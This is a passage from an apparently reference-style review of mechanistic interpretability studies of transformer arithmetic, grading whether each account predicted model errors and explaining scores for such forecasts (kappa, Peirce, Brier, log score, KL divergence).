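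Wen and colleagues chose σ to fit the observed error rates and got about 0.05. With that value, the formula gives an error rate of 42% at a potential of 1.01, 16% at 1.05, 2% at 1.10 and almost zero at 1.50. The fitted curve accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates. As with the coin-toss rule in *AI-rithmetic*, this close fit is only modest evidence, because σ was chosen to match the same errors. The data could have contradicted the shape of the curve, in which errors rise as the potential approaches a whole number from either side.

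The formula fails at the units digit. No columns lie to its right, so the potential is 0, and the formula gives a 50% chance that noise will lower the carry to −1, which is impossible in addition. Wen and colleagues report that the first and last digits of the answer don't follow the usual pattern, so the formula needs an exception for them. They suggest that the carry is less uncertain there.

They then tested sums of four and five numbers. These are a new kind of input because they allow carries of 3 and 4, and the account implies new peaks in the error rate near those values. The periodic pattern persisted, so this part counts as an extension. But they fitted σ again each time, getting 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five, so the account predicted where errors would cluster but not how common they would be. They also found the pattern in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, which is a replication.

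It is less clear how much this forecast depends on looking inside the model. Someone with no access to the activations could rank the sums by risk in the same way, because anyone can calculate the carry potential from the digits in the question, and σ, the one quantity specific to the model, came from its errors. The internal evidence bears on whether the model uses a quantity like the carry potential. When Wen and colleagues pushed activations in the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2, the digit changed after smaller pushes in two borderline examples than in two clear ones.

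They also used probes to correct the model as it wrote. One probe read the last digit of the column sum and another read the carry potential, and the method replaced any digit from the model that was inconsistent with both. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a variant with no tolerance for borderline cases, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. This is good evidence that the carry is the main source of error. But the method needs the model's activations on the question it is answering, so it detects errors as they happen and doesn't predict them from the question alone.

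### Failure in stages

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) studied why tiny transformers trained on two-digit addition fail on three-digit sums. The training data contained all 10,000 two-digit sums, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums covered every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the models had seen every step that column addition requires. Shintani diagnosed one kind of failure, added training examples to repair it, and then diagnosed the errors that remained.

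A one-layer model got 92% of two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056. Including this format in the training data raised accuracy on these sums to 44%.

The next problem was the hundreds digit, which was 0 or 1 in every training answer because two-digit numbers never add up to more than 198. The model could therefore treat this digit as a flag for a carry from the tens. If it did, it would answer 241 + 320 with a 0 in the hundreds place instead of a 5, because the tens don't produce a carry. The logits did show a strong preference for the flag value over the true digit.

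Shintani then trained some models on extra examples aimed at this confusion and others on the same amount of duplicated data. The preference reversed only in the models given the targeted examples. Those models still got at most 4.5% of three-digit sums completely right, because most of their answers had errors in the lower digits.

Those errors persisted even when the first two digits of the answer were right. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, depending on the type of sum, compared with 31–42% for a control. In a larger two-layer model, when the first two digits were right, at least 95% of the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did.

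Random mistakes would produce a pattern similar to this last one, so it is weak evidence about the mechanism. With random tens and units digits, the correct tens digit averages about 6.1 when the tens column produces no carry and 2.8 when it produces one. A model that wrote random wrong digits would therefore be too low by about 1.8 on average without a carry and too high by about 1.9 with one. In the control models, Shintani measured averages of 2.1 too low without a carry and 1.3 too high with one. The final repair is better evidence, because it targeted the direction of the error and raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82% over ten training runs.

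Each diagnosis was made after the errors it explains. The targeted repairs can count as extensions, because someone who only expected the old errors to recur could not have predicted that certain examples would reverse the preference for the flag while an equal amount of other data would not. They are weak extensions, however, because only the training data was new, and the test sums were of the same three types throughout.

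Shintani also relied on answers, logits and summaries of attention, without tracing a circuit. Anyone who noticed that the hundreds digit was never above 1 in the training answers could have predicted the mistake in that digit without this evidence, before training the model.

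## How many accounts predicted and how many explained

Of 17 studies that describe how a transformer does arithmetic, none made a dated forecast of the questions it would get wrong. Five made a weaker kind of prediction, nine explained errors only afterwards, and three did not address errors. No published survey appears to have counted such predictions, so the grades below are this reference's own, and another reader could reasonably grade several studies differently.

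### Which studies count

A study counts if it proposes an internal mechanism by which a transformer does arithmetic, including comparing numbers and checking calculations. This excludes purely behavioural work such as *AI-rithmetic*. It also excludes *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which attributes errors to imprecise attention in tasks with many similar tokens, because its evidence is a formula that agrees with observed error rates rather than a trace of the steps of a calculation inside a model.

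*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* also falls outside the rule, because its probes need activations recorded while the model processes the question. From these, they predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer is correct. Papers that mainly apply an existing account don't count either. For example, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) explains addition in small transformers with subtasks that closely match those in Quirke's hackathon report. The follow-up by Štefánik and colleagues also builds on an existing account, extending earlier work on wave-like number embeddings to more models.

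Each study gets the grade of its highest-graded claim. Grades are based on the paper itself, plus the hackathon report and code page for Quirke and Barez and the preprint for Baeumel and colleagues. If a paper derives a failure from its mechanism and then reports a test, the failure counts as predicted before the test. If the paper doesn't mention any expectation, the errors count as already known before they were explained.

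To count as a prediction, a claim must also follow from the proposed mechanism and concern an intact model. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) writes that models trained on three-digit sums fail "as expected" on six-digit sums, where they got only 10–15% right. But Kruthoff does not derive that expectation from the mechanism, so it does not count as a prediction.

### Seven more studies

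Some accounts of how models reach correct answers concern models that make few errors. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. The model combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with information about its remainder after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. It got 99.74% of some 6,800 test questions right, leaving only about 18 errors to explain.

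When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, it made more errors and showed no sign of the remainder information. Its test accuracy became perfect when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model. This is good causal evidence for their explanation, but it is still post hoc.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) had many errors available but did not analyse them in the main text of *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They copied activations between pairs of questions to find which components affect the answer. In GPT-J, the later MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the MLPs' total effect when the two questions could have different answers. The share fell to 4.4% when the answers were the same, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. These MLPs therefore seem to supply information about the result.

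After the same study fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions with three numbers, the model still got about 60% of them wrong. If the late MLPs supply the result, they should contribute less, or contribute the wrong result, on the questions the model got wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers could have tested this.

Kruthoff's two-layer models answered every three-digit sum correctly, so the errors in that study came from larger language models. On 1,000 four-digit sums, Llemma 7B made about 130 errors and Zephyr 7B about 150. After seeing the answers, Kruthoff classified 64% of Llemma's errors and 74% of Zephyr's as carry mistakes. The study's one-layer models offered a better chance to predict errors from the mechanism, because they were imperfect and their activations never grouped sums by whether a carry was due. This suggests that they should fail mainly on sums with carries.

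Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) also include carries in their explanation in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the working. Accuracy was 1% in the ordinary format and reached 89% when they put a space between digits. In the successful models, the carry into each column appeared as an angle on a ring in the activations.

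The remaining errors were mostly in the two middle digits and almost always off by one. Satariyan and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may get the carry wrong by one, or it may output a neighbouring digit because it also represents digits on a circle. Both produce the same wrong answers, so we can't tell from the errors alone which explanation is right. The location of the errors is weak evidence too. The middle digits depend on the most digit pairs and the largest carries, so anyone who knew long multiplication could have guessed that they would be the hardest.

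Two other studies found a mechanism in one task and then observed it causing errors in another. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is above 32. In GPT-2 small, attention heads pass the first year to late MLPs, which favour larger numbers.

Hanna and colleagues then reversed the sentence, giving the year in which something ended and asking when it had started. GPT-2 still favoured later years, using the same circuit. The researchers do not say that they expected this result, though it would have been an impressive prediction.

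The failing prompts would also have been hard to predict from their account, which explains what the circuit does when it is active but not which prompts activate it. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits, GPT-2 should again have continued with a larger number, but it repeated YY, relying on other heads and MLPs.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, from which they had to infer that they should add an extra 1. In Gemma-2-9B, a few attention heads carry this extra step from the examples to the new question. The same heads contribute to addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 is 50 rather than 48. The researchers sorted base-8 sums by how the correct answer differs from the decimal one:

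| Change needed to the decimal answer | Example | Share the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 7% |
| Both digits | 13 + 35 = 50 | 84% |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16 = 43 | At least 83% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can learn to add 2 but struggles to learn when to do so. Sorting the sums this way could have tested a prediction, as the carry groups did in the lookahead study, but Ye and colleagues did not state one beforehand. Someone who simply expected the model to fall back on decimal arithmetic would also have predicted most of these errors.

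*The Validation Gap* (2025) makes a more explicit prediction about models that check worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The paper identifies "consistency heads", attention heads that seem to compare the result of a calculation with the final answer stated after it. If a model relied on this comparison, it should miss a mistake that appears in both places. The paper derives this prediction from its hypothesis and then reports that all the models had significant difficulty with such mistakes.

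The forecast was fairly risky, because a checker that redid the calculation would catch the mistake. But the researchers had already run prompts of this kind to examine the attention heads, and no public record shows whether they had also seen the models' verdicts, so the claim is an undated prediction.

### The table and the two counts

| Study | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | Undated prediction | They write that analysis predicted the failure on long carry chains |
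| *The Validation Gap* | Undated prediction | Derives from consistency heads that models will miss repeated mistakes |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Extension | Applied one-digit lookahead to six-digit sums on Llama-3 |
| Wen and colleagues | Extension | Applied the noise account to sums of four and five numbers |
| Shintani | Extension | Diagnosed errors, then tested targeted training examples |
| Quirke and colleagues | Post hoc explanation | Explained a one-layer failure that was already known |
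| Nikankin and colleagues | Post hoc explanation | Compared questions after sorting them into right and wrong |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Post hoc explanation | Explained errors of 10 after finding them |
| Kadlčík and colleagues | Post hoc explanation | Looked for misread numbers among known errors |
| Hanna and colleagues | Post hoc explanation | Traced wrong years to the greater-than circuit |
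| Zhou and colleagues | Post hoc explanation | Explained the lower accuracy of models trained from scratch |
| Kruthoff | Post hoc explanation | Classified language models' mistakes as carry errors |
| Ye and colleagues | Post hoc explanation | Explained unadjusted digits in base-8 sums |
| Satariyan and colleagues | Post hoc explanation | Interpreted off-by-one errors as slips in a carry or digit |
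| Stolfo and colleagues | No account of errors | Traced where the result enters the network |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | No account of errors | Found neuron groups using sums without carries |
| Palumbo and colleagues | No account of errors | Studied a network that made no errors on the test questions |

None of the 17 accounts made a dated forecast. Five (29%) count as predictive if undated predictions and extensions are included.

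The loose count depends on several borderline decisions. *The Validation Gap* is about checking arithmetic rather than doing it. Wen and colleagues used carry potential, which anyone can calculate from the question without looking inside the model. Shintani did not trace a circuit. Excluding all three studies would leave 2 out of 14. A more generous reader might count the new tasks tried by Hanna's and Ye's teams as extensions, which would raise the count to 7 out of 17.

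None of these changes affects the strict count. The lookahead rule comes closest to qualifying, but there is no record that its later tests were run after the rule was public. The rest of the literature on arithmetic mechanisms appears to contain no dated forecast of which inputs would fail, although one could have been overlooked in a code repository or a public registry.

### Why the count could mislead

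The order of a paper's sections need not match the order of the work. A team may notice an error, work out a mechanism that explains it, and then present the mechanism first because the paper is clearer that way. The coding would wrongly count this as a prediction. It would also miss a correct prediction of a failure if the team reported only the result.

Machine learning researchers commonly use "predict" to mean that a model agrees with data, whether or not anyone had seen the data first, so the word doesn't reliably show that an account came before the results. Wen and colleagues, for example, describe their framework as "accurately predicting" how error rates rise and fall with the carry potential, but they set the noise level to fit those same error rates.

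Selective reporting is a more serious problem because it can make weak accounts look successful. Suppose 20 teams each make a private forecast that has a one-in-four chance of coming true by luck. On average, five will succeed. If only those five publish their forecasts, readers will see five successful predictions and no failures.

The published record gives some reason to suspect that failed predictions go unreported. All five studies in the loose count report that their expectation held. In the three 2026 papers that listed their predictions, including those that failed, the share that failed ranged from about a fifth to three fifths. Those papers were not about arithmetic mechanisms, so the comparison is rough. Researchers do publish some rejected hypotheses, such as the two that Quirke and colleagues ruled out for their two-layer models. But readers can't know how often researchers tested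 a prediction about which sums would fail and then dropped it.

The grades also don't show whether a prediction came from the mechanism or from what researchers already knew about arithmetic errors. *AI-rithmetic* cites reports of language models' poor arithmetic going back to 2019. Fourteen of the 17 studies date from 2024 or later, after Quirke and Barez had reported that a small transformer fails on long carry chains. A researcher who now predicts trouble with carries may be drawing on the mechanism, on earlier papers or on common sense. Predicting an unexpected pattern, such as GPT-J's errors of 10, would have been more informative, even though the study that found this pattern ranks lower in the table.

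A good study can get a low grade. Stolfo's team wanted to find where a model computes its answers, and Palumbo's team wanted to check a description of an already accurate network. Neither goal required predicting errors. The grade matters only when someone cites such a study as evidence that knowing a mechanism lets us predict failures.

Some accounts of correct answers are open to a different criticism, which is that they leave out carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work on addition circuits in language models does not consider problems with carries. Only about one random three-digit sum in six has no carry in any column (0.55³ ≈ 0.17), so an account based only on such sums leaves out most sums, including those where errors are most likely. The paper adds that no one has found a representation that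 can be changed so that the model writes the right new digit, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest of the calculation intact.

Work on small transformers has come closer to predicting errors. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), another version of the follow-up by Quirke, Neo and Barez, the researchers changed only the carry that decides a particular answer digit. Only that digit changed. Control changes that left the carry the same did not have this effect. A researcher who can identify the deciding carry in this way could look for sums where the unaltered model gets the carry wrong, and list them before checking the model's answers.

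## Scoring a forecast of which inputs fail

The simplest way to score a forecast of which sums a model will get wrong is to compare the predicted error rate with the measured one. For the one-layer addition model, an implied rate of 1.35% was close to the measured 1.26%, but that didn't show whether the sums that failed were the ones predicted.

A list of predicted failures can match the model's error rate exactly and still include very few of the sums the model gets wrong. If the model fails on 100 out of 10,000 sums, a list of 100 sums that has nothing to do with the model should contain about one of the failures. That list would also classify about 9,802 of the 10,000 sums correctly, because nearly all of them are neither on the list nor among the failures.

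Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, make the same argument about image recognition, where people and neural networks can be equally accurate but use very different strategies. They therefore test whether two systems make errors on the same inputs. They treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since Quicksort and Mergesort sort a list in different ways but always give the same result. Even a perfect forecast of a model's failures would therefore be consistent with more than one mechanism.

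### Hits, misses and false alarms

A forecast that lists failures can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Model fails | Model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | Hit | False alarm |
| Not on the list | Miss | Correct rejection |

Three simple scores come from this table:

- The hit rate is the share of the model's failures that were on the list.
- The false alarm rate is the share of the model's correct answers that were on the list.
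- Precision is the share of listed sums that the model got wrong.

In 1884, meteorologists learned why these scores are needed (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). John Finley had issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, and 96.6% were correct. After Finley published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, which gives a hit rate of 55%, a false alarm rate of 2.6% and a precision of 28%.

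Arithmetic errors can be rarer than tornadoes were in Finley's data. In an earlier study, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B got 1.04% of sums wrong, so a forecast of no errors would have been right for nearly 99% of them.

The table below compares three forecasts for an imaginary model that fails on 100 of 10,000 random three-digit sums. The empty forecast lists nothing. The broad forecast lists every sum whose tens digits add up to 9, and all 100 failures are among them. The narrow forecast lists 100 sums, and the model fails on 60 of them.

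| | Empty | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums listed | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| Hit rate | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Precision | Undefined | 10% | 60% |
| Peirce score | 0 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

By accuracy, the empty forecast beats the broad one and nearly equals the narrow one, although it contains no information about which sums fail.

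### Agreement beyond chance

The last two rows of the table correct for this. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between forecast and model with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the forecast lists a fraction *f* of the sums and the model fails on a fraction *m*, chance agreement is *fm* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *m*). For the narrow forecast this is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802. The observed agreement is 0.992, so kappa is 0.0118 / 0.0198, or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

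The philosopher C. S. Peirce responded to Finley's paper with another correction. He imagined that an infallible method made some of the forecasts and a random method made the rest, and he measured success by the infallible method's share. This share equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.52 for Finley. Kappa has a similar interpretation. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two systems have the same accuracy, and one copies some responses from the other and produces the rest independently, kappa is the share it copies.

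*Equitability Revisited*, by Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, describes a basic requirement that such measures give random forecasts and constant forecasts the same expected score. Kappa and the Peirce score give the empty forecast 0, while accuracy gives it 99%.

The two measures rank the other forecasts differently. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that the Peirce score is the only one in the literature that meets their three criteria for forecasts of rare events. However, CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research group, points out that for rare events this score is close to the hit rate. In the table above, 900 false alarms lower the broad forecast's Peirce score by only 0.09.

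That may be reasonable for tornado warnings, where a miss can kill people. It is less suitable for testing an account of the mechanism, because the broad forecast is based only on the task. Kappa and precision give more credit for identifying which of the risky sums will fail. No single score suits every purpose, so researchers should publish the four counts to let readers calculate whichever score they need.

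### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues call kappa "error consistency" when it measures whether two systems are right and wrong on the same inputs. To apply it to an account of a mechanism, a researcher can write the account as a program, run it on the same sums as the model, and mark each answer right or wrong. The sums the program gets wrong are the predicted failures.

In image recognition, this test changed the assessment of CORnet-S, a network its developers had described as the best current model of part of the primate visual system. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the error consistency between CORnet-S and people was only 0.066, compared with 0.331 between two people. Between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, it was 0.711.

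The measure has serious limits for arithmetic. Klein and colleagues show that it is always 0 if one system makes errors and the other makes none, and undefined if neither makes any. An account that always predicts the correct sum therefore scores 0 against any model that sometimes fails, even if it describes the model's successes perfectly.

Kappa is also capped when a forecast lists more or fewer sums than the model gets wrong. The broad forecast above includes every failure, but its kappa is only 0.17 because it lists 1,000 sums, ten times as many as the model gets wrong. That is the highest kappa any forecast of 1,000 sums could get against this model.

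Estimates of error consistency are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend using at least 1,000 trials and keeping accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Most models are far more accurate than that when adding random three-digit numbers.

A researcher can find more failures by testing equal numbers of listed and unlisted sums, chosen at random within each group. Precision stays the same because this sampling doesn't distort the failure rate within either group. The hit rate and kappa change, but the researcher can correct them by weighting each group by its share of the original population.

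Simpler scores also require enough failures. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the width of a confidence interval depends on the number of texts tested, the classifier's performance and how common the category is. With a 1% failure rate, 1,000 sums contain about ten failures. If a forecast correctly predicts six of those ten, the 95% interval for its hit rate is about 31% to 83%. The interval narrows to 50% to 69% if it correctly predicts 60 of 100.

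### Forecasts that give probabilities

Some accounts give the chance of an error instead of a list. Under the one-digit lookahead rule, for instance, a model has a 50% chance of writing the correct hundreds digit when the tens digits add up to 9. Two standard scores apply to such forecasts, and lower is better for both:

- The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of a correct answer and *o* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
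- The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened.

Mistral-7B got the hundreds digit right on 77 of the 100 sums in one of the ambiguous sets, where the units digits produce a carry. A forecast of 50% is off by 0.5 on every sum, so its Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25. A forecast of 77% is off by 0.23 on the 77 correct answers and by 0.77 on the 23 wrong ones, so its score is 0.77 × 0.23² + 0.23 × 0.77² = 0.177. The logarithmic scores are 0.693 for the 50% forecast and 0.539 for the 77% forecast.

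Nobody could have chosen 77% without seeing the results. A fairer comparison is a forecast of 71%, Mistral's accuracy on the other ambiguous set, where no carry arrives. On the first set, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.181, still much better than 0.25.

A forecast that gives every input a 50% chance of failure always has a Brier score of 0.25, whether the model gets half the answers right or all of them. The score is therefore informative only when compared with another forecast's score. DTC's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores*, part of a training guide for weather forecasters, defines skill scores as comparisons with a reference forecast.

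The next table compares the lookahead rule with two other forecasts, using the hundreds-digit results that Baeumel and colleagues reported for all five sets of two-number sums. The first forecast is that the model never makes an error. The second is that the model has a 75% chance of being correct on the ambiguous sets, halfway between guessing and certainty, and a 100% chance on the others. Each figure is a Brier score averaged over the five sets.

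| Forecast | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead rule | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.114 |
| No errors | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.128 |
| 75% on ambiguous sets | 0.077 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

For Mistral, the lookahead rule scores barely better than a forecast of no errors, and for Gemma-2-9B it scores much worse. The rule picks out the right sets but gains little from this because it overestimates the errors in them.

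The logarithmic score would be harsher. Gemma-2-9B got the hundreds digit wrong once on a set where the rule gives a 100% chance of success. That single error would make the rule's overall penalty infinite, because the rule forecast it as impossible. A forecaster can avoid this by never giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

When failures are rare, the logarithmic score is more sensitive to useful information than the Brier score is. Suppose again that 1% of sums fail and that all the failures are among the 10% of sums whose tens digits add up to 9. One forecaster gives every sum a 1% risk of failure. Another gives those sums a 10% risk and the rest none. The second forecast's Brier score is 9% lower than the first's (0.0090 compared with 0.0099), while its logarithmic score is 42% lower (0.033 compared with 0.056).

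### Recalculating the lookahead forecast

The lookahead study's best-known forecast is that models will get the first digit of two-number sums right 97.4% of the time. In the February 2025 preprint, Baeumel and colleagues wrote that this figure corresponds "almost exactly" to the measured accuracies, including 97.46% for Mistral with one solved example in the prompt.

The calculation treats all 19 column sums as equally likely, so it gives a sum of 9 a probability of 5.3% instead of 10%. With the correct probability, guessing wrong on half of these cases lowers the forecast accuracy by 5 percentage points, to 95%. Mistral's 2.54% error rate was about half the 5% that the rule implies, so the close match came from the mistake in the weights.

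The correction has a simple general form. When someone adds several random digits, the last digit of the column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If the largest possible incoming carry is *c*, the outgoing carry is ambiguous for *c* of these ten last digits. With four numbers, for example, *c* is 3 and the ambiguous column sums end in 7, 8 or 9. A coin flip is wrong in half of the ambiguous cases, so

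forecast accuracy = 1 − *c*/20

The table compares this with the published figures. Its last column shows how well a model could do if it also used only the tens digits, but chose the more likely carry instead of picking one at random.

| Numbers added | Published forecast | Recalculated forecast | Best guess from the tens column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90.0% | 96.6% |
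| 4 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70.0% | 93.9% |

For two numbers, the best guess is always "no carry", because the units digits produce a carry only 45% of the time. With more numbers, many ambiguous cases are easy to guess. If four tens digits add up to 29, the carry into the hundreds is 3 unless the units digits add up to less than 10, which happens 7% of the time.

A model that looks only one column ahead could therefore still get about 94% of these carries right when adding seven numbers. The published forecast falls steeply because of the assumption that models guess at random, not because of the limited lookahead. In the preprint, Mistral gets the first digit of seven-number sums right 50.7% of the time, which is too far below 94% for a one-column limit to be the main reason.

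These figures describe the carry into the hundreds column. If the total is over 999, the first digit depends on the carry out of that column instead. This study uses only hundreds digits from 1 to 8, but the recalculated forecast for sums of four numbers is still about 85%.

### Testing the claim of an upper bound

The recalculated forecast assumes that every digit is equally likely. Baeumel and colleagues used numbers from 100 to 899 with totals from 200 to 999, but don't state how they drew them. If all 320,400 allowed pairs were equally likely, the tens digits would add up to 9 in 10.1% of cases. The coin-flip rule would then be right 94.9% of the time, and always guessing "no carry" 96.1%. The second figure is higher than the 95.5% for equally likely digits because the limit on totals rules out some pairs with carries.

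If the first number was instead drawn at random and the second then picked to keep the total below 1,000, the figures would be about 94.2% and 96.6%. Under either method, a model that ignores the units cannot reach an accuracy clearly above 97%.

The measured accuracies for the first digit, from both versions of the study, were:

| Model | Version | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Workshop paper | 98.8% | 99.2% |
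| Gemma-7B | Preprint | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Preprint | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Workshop paper | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Workshop paper | 92.2% | 94.6% |

With 5,000 sums per result, sampling error is about half a percentage point either way. Gemma-2-9B scores clearly above both the coin-flip forecast and the best possible guess from the tens column, so it must sometimes use the units. Gemma-7B also scores above both, at least with an example in the prompt. Mistral's 96.2% is above the coin-flip forecast but not clearly above the best guess, while its 97.5% in the preprint is above both. Gemma-2-2B never scores above either.

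The claimed upper bound therefore fails for two-number sums by a wider margin than the published 97.4% suggested. The coin-flip forecast was not a true upper bound anyway, because a model with the same limited information could do better by making informed guesses.

The results can also be used to check the sampling. If all allowed pairs were equally likely, 3.9% of sums would have tens digits that add up to 9 and a carry from the units, and 6.2% would have such tens digits but no carry. In the sets of 100, Mistral got 23% of the first kind and 29% of the second wrong, and it made no errors on the other three sets. Combining these rates gives an expected accuracy of 97.3% on random sums, but the workshop paper reports 94.0% without an example.

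This gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Either the small sets were easier than typical sums of their kind, or the 5,000 sums were not a random draw from the allowed pairs. We therefore can't use the scores on the small sets to estimate how often Mistral fails on random sums.

### What to report with a forecast

Readers need five pieces of information to judge a forecast of failures. When the forecast comes from a mechanism account, the most important is the score of a rival forecast, preferably one based only on the task, such as a list of every sum whose tens digits add up to 9. The last column shows how much of this information the lookahead study gives for two-number sums.

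| Item | What to state | Lookahead study |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which sums the forecast covers and how the researchers drew them | Gives the range of numbers but not the method of drawing them |
| Base rate | How often the model fails, and how many sums the forecast lists | Gives first-digit error rates of 0.8% to 7.8% in the workshop paper, but not the share of ambiguous sums |
| Rival forecast | What someone could predict without the mechanism | None |
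| Score | The four counts for a list of failures, or a Brier or logarithmic score for probabilities | Overall accuracy, and accuracy on each of the five sets |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals and the number of failures behind them | None |

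## Scoring a forecast of the wrong answers

Two accounts can predict that a model will fail on the same sums but predict different wrong answers. For example, if a model misses a carry in 246 + 155 = 401, one account may predict 301 and another 391. A score that only checks whether the model fails on the predicted sums treats these two forecasts as equal.

Some accounts imply one exact wrong answer for each failing sum. For example, the one-layer network's pseudocode gives 099000 for 77778 + 22222. A researcher can score such a forecast by counting how many of the model's wrong answers it matches. A three-digit sum has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so even a modest rate of exact matches would be unlikely by chance. Most accounts imply only that some kinds of wrong answer should be more common than others, so scoring them requires comparing the predicted distribution of wrong answers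 with the observed one.

### Comparing two error distributions

Suppose a model gets 100 sums wrong. For each one, a researcher finds the first wrong digit and notes whether it is 1 too low, 1 too high or wrong by some other amount. Two forecasts were made of how the errors would divide:

| First wrong digit | Observed | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too low | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 too high | 30% | 40% | 10% |
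| Other | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | | 0.023 | Infinite |
| Log-likelihood | | −92.1 | Minus infinity |

In these definitions, *p* is the observed share of a category, *q* is its forecast share and *n* is the number of errors in it:

- Total variation distance is half the sum of |*p* − *q*|. It equals the share of errors that would have to change category for the forecast to be exactly right.
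- Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*). It is 0 for a perfect match and rises steeply when the forecast gives a low probability to something common.
- Log-likelihood is the sum of *n* ln(*q*), and higher is better.

The last two always rank forecasts in the same order. A forecast that matched the observed shares exactly would have a log-likelihood of −89.8. Forecast A's log-likelihood is 2.3 lower, which is its divergence multiplied by 100, the number of errors.

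Forecast B gets an infinite penalty because it ruled out a kind of error that occurred. The lookahead rule would get the same penalty under the logarithmic score, for the same reason. This is a serious problem for an account written as an exact algorithm, which allows only one wrong answer per sum. Reversing *p* and *q* hides the problem, since forecast B's divergence is then only 0.26.

Reserving a little probability for unexpected errors removes the infinite penalty, but the score depends on how much is reserved. Moving 1% of the probability in forecast B from its largest category to "other" gives a divergence of 0.32, while moving only 0.1% gives 0.55. Researchers should therefore fix the amount before the test. Total variation distance avoids this problem, but it penalizes a forecast of 0% for something that happens 1% of the time no more than a forecast of 50% for something that happens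 51% of the time.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) uses a distribution of multiplication errors that reserves some probability for random mistakes. One category swaps a column total of 9 for 10, or the reverse, which adds or drops a carry. The others add a random number to the answer or replace one digit at random. The researchers chose the categories by inspecting two models' mistakes, then tuned the frequencies using the final accuracy of one of the models, Gemma-2-2B. Many mixtures of errors could produce the same accuracy, so the tuning doesn't show that the frequencies are right.

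A forecast can also match the overall distribution and be wrong about every sum. If half of a model's errors are 1 too low and half are 1 too high, a forecast that predicts the opposite error on each sum still has a total variation distance of 0. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the distributions separately for each kind of sum, or by scoring the probability the forecast gave to the model's actual wrong answer on each sum.

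### The noise ceiling

Even a forecast with the right probabilities won't match a sample of errors perfectly. The noise ceiling is the best score a correct forecast can be expected to get. If the true shares in the example are 60%, 30% and 10%, the total variation distance between them and the shares in a sample of 100 errors will average about 0.05. With 1,000 errors, the average distance falls to about 0.016.

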